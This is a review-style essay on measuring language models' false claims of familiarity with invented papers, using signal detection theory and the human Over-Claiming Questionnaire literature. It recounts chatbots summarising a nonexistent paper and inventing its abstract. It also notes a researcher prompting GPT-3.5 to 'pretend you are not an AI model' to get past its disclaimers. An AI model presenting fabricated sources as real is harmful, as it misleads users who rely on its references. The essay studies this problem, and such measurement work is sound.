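# Measuring language models' tendency to claim familiarity with sources they do not know

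## What a false claim of familiarity is and how it is scored

Overclaiming means claiming to know something that one cannot know, typically because someone invented it for a test. People overclaim about books, names and technical terms that do not exist, and psychologists measure this with questionnaires that mix invented items with real ones. Language models also overclaim, and may describe the argument and findings of a paper that nobody wrote. The psychologists' method applies fairly directly to models, since it only requires counting how many real items and how many invented items the respondent claims to know. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, turns those counts into two scores, which measure how well the respondent tells real items from invented ones and how readily it claims to know items of either kind.

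*A Case of Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Hallucination* (Colasacco and Born, 2024) describes a typical exchange. Hayley Born was preparing a presentation and asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, for references. One was "Telemedicine for the management of airway stenosis", supposedly published in 2022 in a genuine medical journal. Born could not find it. According to Scimex's *AI chatbots 'hallucinate' a research paper that doesn't exist*, she then asked Bard to summarise the article, which it quickly did. After searching again without success, she asked whether the paper existed, and Bard apologised and said it did not. She then tried Microsoft's chatbot, which claimed to have found the article and supplied an abstract.

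In that account, Bard does not explicitly claim to know the paper, but its summary implies that it does. This counts as a familiarity claim, which is any answer that states or implies that the respondent knows the item. The wording of the request matters because asking for a summary, unlike asking whether the paper exists, presupposes its existence. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested six newer, widely used open models on tens of thousands of invented terms and names. The models gave an answer 33.4% of the time when asked what the name meant and 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed.

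Bard's retraction doesn't prove that the model could tell all along that the paper was fake. Born's last question was leading, and a chatbot that withdraws any paper whose existence the user doubts would have replied in the same way about a real one. To find out whether Bard was doing this, someone would have had to ask it about real papers as well.

Not every current system fails as Bard did. *MuninAI* (2026) reports that MuninAI, a research assistant that groups can run on their own computers, correctly declined 98% of requests about 100 fabricated papers with one recent Qwen model and 100% with another. Both models could search the web, so the figures measure the ability to look a paper up more than knowledge of it.

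### What it can mean for a model to know a source

A person knows a paper if they have read it or at least heard of it. For a language model, knowing a paper can mean meeting any of three conditions, and a model can meet one without meeting the others.

Outsiders usually have to infer whether a paper's text was in a model's training data. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the model three snippets of text and the title of a well-known paper, and asks it to rank the snippets by how likely they are to appear in that paper. A good ranking is some evidence that the model trained on the text, but the model could also do well by matching the snippets to the title's subject.

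Being able to recall what the paper contains is a stronger condition. *ScienceMeter* (2025) tests something close to it with a prompt that gives a paper's title and asks for its main scientific claim. A model may fail even if the paper was in its training data, because it may retain nothing specific about a little-cited article.

A model may also recognise only the name of a source, much as a person may be sure of having heard of an author without being able to name any of their books. The closest example concerns research questions rather than titles. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) found that models often recognise that researchers have studied a question even when the material they are given doesn't include the paper that answers it. A separate check recorded whether the model could name that paper without search or any supplied papers.

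The question a test asks determines which of these conditions it measures. A model that recognises a paper's title but remembers nothing else is truthful when it says it has heard of the paper, but would have to make up a summary. Invented papers are useful in tests because they fail every condition. There was no text to train on, there is no content to recall, and the title refers to no real paper. A claim to know an invented paper is therefore false whatever the tester means by knowing.

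A paper can exist and still be unknown to the model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) accounts for this by using three groups of questions: those answered by well-known papers, those answered by real but rarely cited papers, and those with no correct citation. If a model fabricates references simply because it cannot retrieve the right one, it should behave about the same on the last two groups, since it cannot produce a correct citation for either.

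### Targets and foils

A familiarity test contains real items, called targets, and invented items made to look like them, called foils. The model either claims to know an item or does not, which gives four possible outcomes across the two types of item.

| | Model claims to know it | Model does not claim to know it |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** (real paper) | Hit | Miss |
| **Foil** (invented paper) | False alarm | Correct rejection |

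The hit rate is the share of targets that the model claims to know, and the false-alarm rate is the share of foils it claims to know. The remaining targets are misses and the remaining foils are correct rejections, so these two rates describe the whole table.

The word "miss" is unfair in one respect, because a model that says it does not know an obscure but real paper may well be telling the truth. The scoring still counts this as a miss because the tester knows only that the paper is real. The hit rate therefore depends on the tester's choice of targets as well as the model, so two models are comparable only if they are tested on the same list.

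Bard's phantom article would not strictly count as a foil either, because Bard produced the title, whereas a tester chooses foils in advance and gives the same ones to every model.

### Signal detection theory

Psychologists first used signal detection theory to study perception, for instance whether a listener could hear a faint tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses, from lie detection to medical diagnosis. The use most similar to this one is in memory research, where people study a list of words and later say whether each word in a longer list was on the first one. The theory assumes that every word feels familiar to some degree, and that the person answers yes when this familiarity exceeds a threshold, called the criterion.

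Each paper's title evokes some strength of familiarity, which varies a good deal among both real papers (targets) and invented ones (foils). Some real papers are famous and others are obscure, while some invented titles sound odd and others string together phrases that occur in hundreds of genuine titles. If we plot how often each strength occurs, we get two overlapping bell-shaped curves, with the one for targets further to the right. No threshold separates the two groups perfectly, because some foils seem more familiar than some targets. Lowering the threshold counts more real papers as familiar, but also more invented ones.

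The theory requires only a quantity that tends to be higher for one kind of item than for the other, not a feeling of familiarity. The probabilities that a language model assigns to text are candidates. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the probabilities that models assign to the key word in different sorts of statement. Statements about the real world generally scored highest, whether true or false, followed by statements about fictional things and then statements about synthetic things. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, uses the probability of the model's whole answer, adjusted for length, as the evidence, and describes the comparison with a human observer as "functional, not literal". That seems right, because the theory is a way of splitting a score into parts, and it can do this without being a true account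 of what happens inside the model.

The formulas follow from the picture. They use a function, z(p), which gives the point that has a proportion p of the standard normal curve (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) to its left. Half the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.50) = 0. Higher proportions give positive values, such as z(0.60) = 0.25 and z(0.90) = 1.28. The curve is symmetric, so z(0.40) = -0.25 and z(0.10) = -1.28. Spreadsheets have this function built in, and in Excel it is called NORMSINV.

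Now put the peak of the foil curve at 0, give both curves a standard deviation of 1, and call the distance between the two peaks d′ (read "d-prime"). The target curve then peaks at d′. Suppose the threshold lies at t. The false-alarm rate is the share of the foil curve to the right of t, which means that t = −z(false-alarm rate). The hit rate is the share of the target curve to the right of t, which means that d′ − t = z(hit rate). Adding the two equations removes t:

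d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

This is the sensitivity. A value of 0 means that the model cannot tell real papers from invented ones, and larger values mean that it does so better. The other score, c, is the distance of the threshold from the point midway between the peaks, t − d′/2. Substituting for t and d′ gives:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A negative c means that the threshold is low and the model claims familiarity readily. A positive c means that it is reluctant.

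Researchers have recently applied the same two formulas to other decisions by language models. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies them to refusals, counting it as a hit when a model refuses an unsafe request and as a false alarm when it refuses a safe one. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) counts it as a hit when a model acts when it should. The sign of c depends on which response the researcher treats as "yes", so that choice is worth checking before comparing values across papers.

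### Two models with the same sensitivity

Suppose we ask two models about 100 real papers and 100 invented ones. Model A claims to know 90 of the real papers and 40 of the invented ones, while Model B claims to know 60 and 10, respectively.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.28 | −0.25 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
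| Model B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −1.28 | 1.53 | +0.51 |

Models A and B have identical sensitivity. Both have a foil curve that peaks at 0 and a target curve that peaks at 1.53. They differ only in their thresholds, which are 0.25 for Model A and 1.28 for Model B, the stricter of the two.

Someone who tested only the invented papers would see 40 false claims from Model A and 10 from Model B, and would probably conclude that Model B has a much better grasp of the limits of its knowledge. They would not see that Model B also denies knowing 30 real papers that Model A claims to know. Testing more invented papers would not help, because the false-alarm rate gives only one equation with two unknowns: z(false-alarm rate) = −(d′/2 + c). Every combination of d′ and c for which d′/2 + c = 1.28 produces a false-alarm rate of 10 in 100. Model B is one such case. Another is a Model C that claims to know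 10 of the invented papers and 10 of the real ones. Model C cannot tell the two apart at all (d′ = 0), but it gets the same score as Model B on a test made only of invented papers.

The share of right answers is not a safe substitute for d′, because it also depends on the model's threshold. Models A and B both get 150 of 200 items right, but only because their thresholds lie equally far from the midpoint on opposite sides. A model with the same d′ of 1.53 and a c of −1.5 would claim to know about 99 real papers and 77 invented ones, and would get 61% of items right instead of 75%. Stanislaw and Todorov give the same warning about the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which people sometimes use as a corrected score.

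*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that a model may hallucinate because it lacks the knowledge or because its criterion is too liberal. These causes need different remedies. A stricter instruction might be enough to fix Model A, but it would only make a model whose two curves coincide answer "no" more often.

Some evidence suggests that differences like the one between A and B are common among real models. Jung and Gonen found that the models which abstain most on invented concepts also tend to abstain relatively often on existing ones, as we would expect if the models differ largely in their thresholds. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which scores whether AI agents decline tasks they should decline, has a clearer example. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, d′ hardly moved, from 1.27 to 1.32, while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76. Since abstaining is the "yes" response in that study, the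 newer model was more inclined to go ahead but about as good at judging when it should. The tasks don't involve papers or books, so this shows only that such a shift can happen.

Prompts can also move the threshold. *Represented but misread* (2026) used prompts to bias models toward one answer or the other and checked whether only c changed. In the 14 comparisons where the answers had room to move in either direction, c shifted reliably in all 14 and d′ shifted reliably in 3. Across all 72 comparisons, the change in d′ averaged 0.14, with no consistent direction. The paper concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and prompt together. A familiarity test result such as "Model A has a c of −0.51" is therefore incomplete without the wording of the question.

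Cacioli varied temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, and expected this to change only the threshold. It also changed the measured sensitivity, partly because a model can give a different answer at a different temperature.

### Rates of 0 or 1, and unequal curves

If a model claims none of the foils, its false-alarm rate is 0 and z(0) is minus infinity, so the formulas give no finite values. The usual fix is the log-linear rule, which adds 0.5 to each of the four cells of the table, so that 0 claims out of 100 becomes 0.5 out of 101. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, used simulations to compare this rule with replacing only the extreme rates. The log-linear rule usually distorted d′ less, and its error always made d′ too low. The rule lowers Model A's d′ only slightly, from 1.53 to 1.51. But when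 a model claims no foils, the corrected d′ depends heavily on the number of foils. If the model claims 60 of 100 real papers, its d′ is 2.83 with 100 foils and 2.23 with 20.

The formulas also assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. When they are not, d′ changes with the threshold even though the overlap between the curves stays the same. In Stanislaw and Todorov's invented data for one observer, d′ ranges from 0.84 to 1.86 depending on the threshold for answering yes.

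The assumption of equal widths may not hold for language models. Cacioli tested three small models on trivia questions and found unequal widths in all 42 conditions. The estimated ratio of the narrower curve's width to the wider one's was about 0.6 for the two models trained to follow instructions, compared with roughly 0.8 in human recognition memory. The study compared right answers with wrong ones rather than real items with invented ones, so this ratio may not apply here. If it did, and the target curve were the wider one, the comparison of our two models would change. A stricter Model A that claimed only 10 foils would still claim about 75 real papers, while Model B claims 60, so Model B would be the worse discriminator.

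Asking a model to rate its familiarity with a paper from 0 to 10 takes almost no more effort than asking whether it knows the paper. The ratings can show whether the widths are equal, because each step on the scale serves as a separate threshold with its own hit and false-alarm rates. A single yes-or-no question gives only one pair of rates, which is not enough to tell.

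## The over-claiming questionnaire and what it measures in people

Researchers asked people about invented things long before anyone scored the answers with signal detection theory. In 1972 Phillips and Clancy asked survey respondents about new books, films and television programmes and added up the claims. All the items were invented, so there were no real ones for comparison. Twenty years later Stanovich and Cunningham mixed real authors with an equal number of invented ones. They treated false claims as a nuisance to remove, and subtracted the share of invented names a person claimed from the share of real ones to get a fair estimate of how many authors the person knew.

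In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) studied the false claims themselves as a way to detect self-enhancement, the habit of describing oneself too flatteringly. Ordinary questionnaires are bad at detecting it, because if someone says they never swear, the psychologist usually cannot tell whether they are exaggerating or telling the truth. But someone who claims to know an invented chemical has certainly claimed too much.

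### How the questionnaire works

The Over-Claiming Questionnaire has 150 items in ten categories, which include books and poems, authors and characters, the physical sciences, and consumer products. Paulhus and colleagues drew on the list of names and terms at the back of E. D. Hirsch's book *Cultural Literacy*. Each category has 12 real items, called targets, and 3 invented ones, called foils. The physical sciences page lists the Manhattan Project, plate tectonics and photons alongside the foils "cholarine" and "ultra-lipid". Respondents rate their familiarity with every item from 0 (never heard of it) to 6 (know it very well).

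The scoring uses d′ and c, which need yes-or-no answers rather than ratings. Paulhus and colleagues therefore convert the ratings six times, each with a different cutoff. The most lenient cutoff counts any rating above 0 as a claim to know the item, the next counts any rating above 1, and so on up to the strictest, which counts only a 6. The average of the six values of d′ is the person's accuracy score. The bias score is the average of the six values of c with its sign reversed, so a high score means that the person readily claims to know items.

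A respondent who rates 72 of the 120 real items and 9 of the 30 foils above 0 has rates of 0.60 and 0.30, which give a d′ of 0.78 and a c of 0.14. If the same respondent rates 36 real items and 3 foils above 3, the rates at that cutoff are 0.30 and 0.10, so d′ is 0.76 and c is 0.90. The stricter cutoff hardly changes d′ but raises c substantially. Because the bias score averages over all six cutoffs, it depends on how high a person's ratings go as well as on how many items they claim.

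Counting the claimed foils is simpler than computing c, and Paulhus and colleagues say that it gives similar results. They prefer c because the false-alarm rate, the share of foils claimed, often rises with the hit rate and so partly reflects real knowledge. They also consider the false-alarm rate less reliable because it uses only a fifth of the answers.

In their first main study, 137 Canadian students claimed familiarity with 44% of the real items and 25% of the foils at the most lenient cutoff. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.52 and a c of about 0.41. The c is positive probably because many students had never heard of many of the real items, which raises c just as reluctance to claim familiarity would. Reluctance is the usual reading of a positive c, but it would be odd in students who claimed a quarter of the foils.

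### What the two scores correlate with

In a preliminary study of 44 students, the accuracy score correlated at .48 with an IQ test, and the bias score at .40 with how knowledgeable the students thought they were. When the students took the questionnaire again eight weeks later, their accuracy scores correlated at .76 with the earlier ones and their bias scores at .80. People who overclaimed in one category also tended to do so in the others. Reversing the rating scale for one category did not change this pattern, so the high scorers were not simply favoring high numbers.

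In the study of 137 students, Paulhus and colleagues compared the bias score with several other signs of self-enhancement. The students took an IQ test and personality questionnaires, met in groups of four or five for seven weeks, and then rated themselves and one another. The researchers report standardised regression coefficients, which show how strongly one score is related to a measure when the other score is held constant.

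The accuracy score predicted IQ (.52) but not narcissism. The bias score predicted narcissism (.35) and self-deceptive enhancement (.30), a scale that measures exaggerated claims people believe about themselves. It also predicted how far students rated their own intelligence above their IQ score (.25) and how much more favorably they rated their own personality than their group did (.22). Group members more often described students with high bias scores as boastful or egotistical (.35).

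These correlations are moderate at best. A coefficient of .35 leaves nearly nine tenths of the variation in narcissism unexplained. The bias score also correlated weakly but significantly with IQ (.17), so it was not quite as independent of ability as the paper's subtitle suggests.

The bias score did not predict scores on impression management, a scale that measures how much people deliberately present themselves well to others. This suggests that students who claimed to know foils were mostly not trying to fool anyone. Paulhus and colleagues conclude that habitual overclaimers believe their own claims.

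### Warnings and requests to fake

If people claim foils because nobody has told them that any exist, a warning should reduce overclaiming. Paulhus and colleagues gave a 90-item version to 239 students. The cover sheet warned some students that some items did not exist and told the rest that some items were very difficult. The warned students had lower bias scores, though the effect was small (.19). Narcissistic students still overclaimed more than others (.26), and the warning reduced their overclaiming about as much as it did other students'.

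The comparison is flawed because the analysis left out warned students who had not noticed the warning, which removed inattentive people from only one group. Students' recall of the warning was also a doubtful measure, since narcissistic students more often said they had seen it, whether or not they had.

In another experiment, Paulhus and colleagues asked 76 students to answer one 30-item version honestly and then a second to make the best possible impression. Bias scores rose clearly under the second instruction, even though everyone had been warned about foils and promised anonymity. The correlation between bias scores and narcissism was .21 when students answered honestly and .17 when they tried to impress. The researchers estimate that these would have been .34 and .29 with full-length questionnaires.

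Instructions can therefore raise or lower the threshold for claiming familiarity. The paper reports how each instruction changed the bias score but not how it changed the accuracy score, so we can't tell what happened to sensitivity in either experiment.

### Feeling like an expert

Narcissism is a broad trait, and most people who claim to know an invented term are not especially narcissistic. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) examined a more ordinary cause, how much people think they know about the subject. Their five studies had 570 participants in total, according to *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine.

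Business Insider's *The surprising danger of becoming an expert in your field* describes the first study, in which 100 participants rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 terms. Most were real, such as "inflation" and "Roth IRA" (an American retirement account), but three were invented, including "pre-rated stocks". People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. A companion study found the same.

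The next study tested whether the effect was specific to each of several subjects, such as biology. People who thought highly of their knowledge of a subject overclaimed in that subject in particular. This is evidence against the idea that some people just claim everything, but it doesn't contradict the finding of Paulhus and colleagues that people who overclaim in one category tend to overclaim in others. A general tendency and a subject-specific one could both contribute to the same score.

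In the next study, the researchers warned participants that some of the concepts were fictitious, but the relationship between self-rated knowledge and overclaiming did not shrink. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning reason that if people claimed to know invented terms to look good, those who wanted to look like experts would have been more careful once they knew they could be caught. The Association for Psychological Science's *Impossible Knowledge* therefore describes people who overclaim as mistaken rather than dishonest.

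These findings are all correlational, and people who feel like experts may differ from others in many ways, so the last study changed how expert people felt. One of its three groups took an easy geography quiz. Scientific American's *You Don't Know as Much as You Think* reports that this group came to think it knew more about geography, and then claimed to know more invented places in the United States. An easy quiz teaches people almost nothing about places that do not exist, so the change in self-opinion is the most natural explanation.

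The same three psychologists later found that a list can have much the same effect as a quiz. According to OBHDP (2025), the newsletter of a journal on organisational behaviour, they ran seven studies in which invented terms appeared among either familiar or unfamiliar real ones. People were more likely to claim to know "reversed index" when it appeared with "bond" and "debt" than when it appeared with "hurdle rate" and "realized volatility". The proposed explanation is that people notice that they know most of the list, infer that they know the subject, and conclude that they probably know the remaining terms too. The false-alarm rate on such a test therefore depends partly on the targets, even if the foils never change.

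In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) separated knowledge from the feeling of knowledge and pooled 17 of their own studies in a meta-analysis. True expertise gave modest protection against overclaiming, while feeling like an expert made overclaiming more likely (OBHDP, 2024). The protection was greater among people who thought of themselves as experts. In signal detection terms, one could say that real knowledge moves the two curves apart, whereas confidence lowers the threshold. Since people who know a lot also tend to feel knowledgeable, a study that measures only knowledge or only the feeling of it can easily produce a misleading result.

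### Invented mathematics in a school survey

The largest body of evidence comes from the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds around the world. In its 2012 background questionnaire, pupils rated their familiarity with 16 mathematical concepts on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well, understand the concept". Three of the concepts, "proper number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction", were invented.

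Jerrim, Parker and Shure (2023), in *Overclaiming. An international investigation using PISA data*, analysed the answers of 40,550 pupils in nine English-speaking countries, counting the four parts of the United Kingdom separately. They combined the three foil ratings into a single scale. Boys scored higher than girls in all nine countries, by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations in most of them. Pupils from better-off families scored higher than those from poorer ones, by almost 0.3 standard deviations in New Zealand and by less than about 0.15 in England and Canada. The United States and Canada had the highest averages and Scotland the lowest, with a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations.

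The pupils who overclaimed most also thought more highly of their own abilities. Two thirds of the top quarter on the scale were confident that they could calculate a car's petrol consumption, compared with 40% of the bottom quarter. To account for differences in mathematical ability, Jerrim and colleagues compared pupils with the same PISA test results, background and school. The top quarter's confidence in its mathematical skills was still more than 0.4 standard deviations higher than the bottom quarter's. This agrees well with the work on perceived expertise, and the sample is about seventy times as large.

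Three foils is very few, and one of them is questionable. Pupils in the middle half of the scale often claimed "proper number" but neither of the other two. The term looks a lot like "proper fraction", which is real, and Jerrim and colleagues suspect that these pupils misread it, perhaps by going through the list too quickly. They therefore compare only the top and bottom quarters.

The scale also leaves out the 13 real concepts, so it works like a false-alarm rate and cannot separate sensitivity from the criterion. But PISA data can be used to estimate both accuracy and exaggeration, as in a 2018 analysis by Vonkova, Papajoanu and Stipek that Jerrim and colleagues mention. In that analysis, southern Europeans exaggerated most and western Europeans least.

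### Why people claim foils

*Bible Overclaiming and Intimate Partner Violence*, which measures claims to know invented biblical characters and events, notes that no single theory fully explains overclaiming. Researchers have proposed at least four explanations with different predictions.

Carelessness is the easiest of these explanations to test. A pupil who ticks the top box all the way down the page will claim every foil without meaning anything by it. Jerrim and colleagues compared the scale with pupils' ratings, from 0 to 10, of how hard they had tried on the PISA test, and found a correlation of 0.01. Perhaps more convincingly, only 29% of the quarter who over-claimed most said that they give up easily when faced with a problem, compared with 47% of the quarter who over-claimed least. Someone who ticked the top box for everything would have agreed with that statement too. Careless answering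 probably adds some noise to the scores, but it can't produce this pattern.

Faking is harder to rule out, since the experiment with 76 students showed that people can and will fake if asked. Employers would like to use overclaiming to detect faking, because job applicants have a reason to exaggerate. *Liar! liar! (when stakes are higher)*, by Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues, examined whether this could work. Jerrim and colleagues report that the study found people overclaimed most when the questions concerned knowledge relevant to the job. This is what we would expect if applicants were faking, although they may also sincerely feel most expert in the field where they are applying for work.

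Personality data, however, suggest that foil claims are usually not lies. If they were, people who score low on Honesty-Humility, a trait that covers sincerity and modesty, should make more of them. Lee (2016), in *Honesty-Humility and the Overclaiming Technique*, expected this at least when people had something to gain, so imitated a job selection procedure with students and online workers. Honesty-Humility and overclaiming remained unrelated. Jerrim and colleagues cite two further studies with similar results, by Dunlop and others in 2017 and by Goecke and others in 2022, the latter with 897 German children. It seems that people claim more foils when they are trying to impress, but that most who claim them in an ordinary questionnaire are not.

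The two remaining explanations, self-enhancement and honest error, are closer than the debate sometimes suggests, because on both views the person is usually sincere. They differ on what causes the mistake. On the self-enhancement view, people find invented terms familiar because they like to think of themselves as knowledgeable. On the honest-error view, which doesn't require vanity, they are making a reasonable guess about what they probably know, or the term resembles something they have seen.

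If self-enhancement is the main cause, the bias score should go with narcissism. The published figures have tended to get smaller.

| Study | Participants | Relationship with narcissism |
|---|---|---|
| Paulhus and colleagues, Study 1 | 137 students | .35 |
| Paulhus and colleagues, Study 2 (warning) | 239 students | .26 |
| Paulhus and colleagues, Study 3 (honest answers) | 76 students | .21 |
| Paulhus and colleagues, Study 4 | 157 students | .19 |
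| Online study cited by Keller and colleagues | More than 1,500 people | .12 |
| Keller and colleagues | 168 people, mostly students | About .04 |

The last two rows come from *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* by Keller, Bieleke and colleagues (2021), who gave participants 13 real and 3 invented mathematical concepts, modelled on the PISA list. 64% of participants claimed at least some familiarity with an invented concept. Overclaiming correlated with confidence in solving mathematical problems (.30) but not with narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism. The sample was large enough to detect a correlation of about .21 reliably, so it would very probably have revealed a relationship as strong as the .35 from 2003, but it could easily have missed one of .12.

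Ludeke and Makransky (2016), in *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?*, ran a more direct test. They compared how 704 adults from the general population rated their own personality and ability with ratings from people who knew them and with scores on an ability test. People who rated themselves more favourably than these other measures did should also have higher bias scores. Paulhus and colleagues had found this relationship in their 137 students, but Ludeke and Makransky found minimal support for it.

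One answer from defenders of the technique is statistical. Paulhus and colleagues argue that accuracy and bias mask each other's relationships with other measures, so plain correlations look too small unless the analysis controls for accuracy. In their fourth study, the false-alarm rate correlated with self-esteem at .17, and at .26 after controlling for the hit rate. Keller and colleagues based their correlations only on the foils, so these may be somewhat too low. But this cannot explain much of the decline in the table, because the first study's coefficients imply a plain correlation of about .32 between bias and narcissism, only slightly below .35.

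A better answer is that Keller and colleagues used a very short measure of narcissism, as they acknowledge, and that three mathematical foils are a poor substitute for thirty on varied subjects. In *The construct validity of over-claming as a measure of egoistic enhancement*, Tonković, Galić and Jerneić gave the Over-Claiming Questionnaire to 382 people and found that scores correlated more strongly with exaggerating one's talents and status than with exaggerating one's virtue, as Paulhus had predicted. The Paulhus Lab maintains that extensive research has confirmed the technique's value, but it cites the 2003 studies, which can hardly settle whether later samples show the same thing.

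There is also reason to expect the 2003 figures to be too high, because Paulhus and colleagues kept foils that "worked", meaning they helped to distinguish narcissists from other people. Choosing foils this way makes a correlation with narcissism more likely, and some of it may disappear when someone else writes new ones. The people who put "subjunctive scaling" in the PISA survey did not choose foils this way.

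The case that overclaiming can be honest error rests partly on the foils. Paulhus and colleagues concede that "cholarine" may attract people who have heard of chlorine, and that some respondents may take it for a misprint. Someone who knows no chemistry would make neither mistake. They also report early evidence from their laboratory that a general memory bias, unrelated to narcissism, partly determines the bias score. The 2017 study by Dunlop and others found that overclaiming is associated with openness to experience, and its title attributes this to the knowledge that curious people accumulate. A person who has read widely has come across many terms that sound like the foils.

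This does not quite fit with the finding that true expertise offers some protection against over-claiming. The two may be compatible if broad reading leaves people with many half-remembered names, while expertise in a subject lets them notice when a term doesn't belong to it. None of these studies tested that directly. A direct test would need foils that vary in how closely they resemble real terms.

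Overclaiming can be an honest error and still reflect a flattering self-image. In the PISA data, the pupils who overclaimed most also gave more answers that reflected well on them. Asked what they would do if their phone stopped sending messages, 41% said they would read the manual, compared with 30% of those who overclaimed least. They were also more likely to say that they persevere and that they are happy at school. They may be diligent and cheerful, but a general habit of describing themselves favourably would produce the same answers. Overall, strong evidence from several research groups links overclaiming to confidence in one's own knowledge, while the evidence for a link with narcissism is weak and may depend on the choice of foils.

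### What a bias score permits

An earlier version of the PISA paper shows how easily researchers can read too much into these data. The title of Jerrim, Parker and Shure (2019), *Bullshitters. Who Are They and What Do We Know about Their Lives?*, uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for someone who has no concern for the truth. But three ratings of invented concepts cannot show whether a pupil was indifferent to the truth, sincerely confused or showing off. The 2023 version uses the same data but calls the behaviour overclaiming, which doesn't imply a particular cause.

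The human studies support some firm conclusions about behaviour. People who answer the same list differ in how readily they claim foils, and in the preliminary study these differences were fairly stable over eight weeks. How often they claim foils also depends on the subject, the instructions and the other items on the list, so a score from mathematical terms is weak evidence about how someone would answer a list of book titles. To explain why a person overclaims, researchers needed evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as peer ratings, an ability test or an experiment that gave people a reason to impress.

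Explaining a language model's score requires the same sort of additional evidence. When researchers give GPT models a questionnaire of this kind, a high bias score would show that a model readily claims familiarity under that wording. It would not show that the model is vain or trying to deceive anyone, since the score does not establish either even in people, for whom both are possible explanations.

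## Asking models to rate their own familiarity

Only one published study appears to have given the Over-Claiming Questionnaire to a language model. In June 2023, Ann Speed of Sandia National Laboratories gave it to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT when it launched (*Assessing the nature of large language models*, 2023). GPT-3.5 scored perfectly twice, and Speed then dropped the questionnaire as useless for detecting hallucination. But when another group asked 57 models how much is known about invented bacteria, the worst model claimed that at least a little was known about 92% of them. The two studies used different models, items and questions, any of which could explain part of the difference.

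### GPT-3.5 and the human questionnaire

Speed wanted to find out how human-like GPT-3.5 was, and especially whether its answers stayed as stable over several weeks as a person's would. The questionnaire was one of several cognitive and personality tests. Sandia's policies at the time prohibited using language models on its computers, so Speed typed each item on a personal iPad. A full session took more than three hours.

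OpenAI's models tended to answer personality questions with a reminder that they were AI systems without opinions or feelings. To get around this, Speed asked GPT-3.5 to "pretend you are not an AI model" and then gave it roughly the instructions that a human participant would receive. The model always agreed to pretend, but it was unclear how it did so. When Speed asked, it sometimes said it had created a persona from positive human traits, and sometimes that it was answering as it thought a human would.

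The pretence makes a familiarity rating hard to interpret, because the rating could describe what the model knows or what the imaginary person knows. The Canadian students in the 2003 study claimed to know fewer than half of the real items and some of the foils. If GPT-3.5 had imitated someone like them well, it would have scored far from perfectly.

Speed doesn't define a perfect score or report how many real items GPT-3.5 claimed to know. The score presumably means at least that GPT-3.5 claimed none of the foils, but a model that answered "never heard of it" to every item would also claim none. Suppose GPT-3.5 took the full version and claimed all 120 real items and none of the 30 foils. With the log-linear correction, its d′ would be 4.78 and its c would be −0.25. The negative c would arise only because the list has four times as many real items as foils, not because the model claims familiarity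 readily.

Thirty foils are also too few to show that a model never overclaims. A model that claims to know 1 foil in 11 would still make no false claims on 30 foils about 6% of the time. The second session adds little, because Speed held it a day after the first with the same questionnaire.

GPT-3.5's perfect score is surprising given its other results. It scored above the human average for narcissism in every session except one in which Speed asked for a persona with negative traits. It also answered "true" to 77% of the statements in the MMPI-2, a long clinical questionnaire. A person who agreed that readily would probably claim to know some foils, and a narcissistic person might too. One model is too small a sample to test either relationship, but these results give no reason to assume that a model's answers on different scales are related in the way a person's are.

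### Why GPT-3.5 claimed no foils

The most likely explanation is that the foils were too easy for a language model. Students claim to know "cholarine" because they half remember chlorine. But in the training data of a model trained on much of the web, chlorine and plate tectonics appear in a vast number of documents and "cholarine" in hardly any. The familiarity curves for real and invented items would then barely overlap, so almost any threshold would give a perfect score.

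To test this, a researcher could vary how closely the foils resemble real terms. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) used a similar design with trivia. For each of 1,929 questions, GPT-4o wrote a plausible wrong answer, an obviously wrong one and one from an unrelated subject. The paper then computed d′ and c for another model's judgements of each kind. Using invented terms instead of wrong answers, the same design would show whether a model that scores perfectly still does so when the foils are harder.

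The questionnaire may also have been in GPT-3.5's training data, since Paulhus and colleagues had published it twenty years earlier. Speed was not very worried about this, because many of the tests are hard to find and GPT-3.5's answers varied considerably between sessions, which would be odd if it had memorised them. Speed also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether they had seen certain puzzles before, and found that their replies were unrelated to whether they solved the puzzles.

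These arguments are weak when applied to the Over-Claiming Questionnaire. GPT-3.5's score on it did not vary. Asking a model whether it has seen a puzzle also relies on the model's own report of what it knows, which is what an over-claiming test is meant to check.

Newer evidence suggests that models rarely memorise questionnaires word for word. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested whether 37 models could recite items from the Lithuanian versions of psychological questionnaires. The rate of high recall was at most 4.7%, and it was zero for 22 of the models. The models may still have seen the English versions, and a model could learn that "cholarine" is fake without being able to recite the list it appears in.

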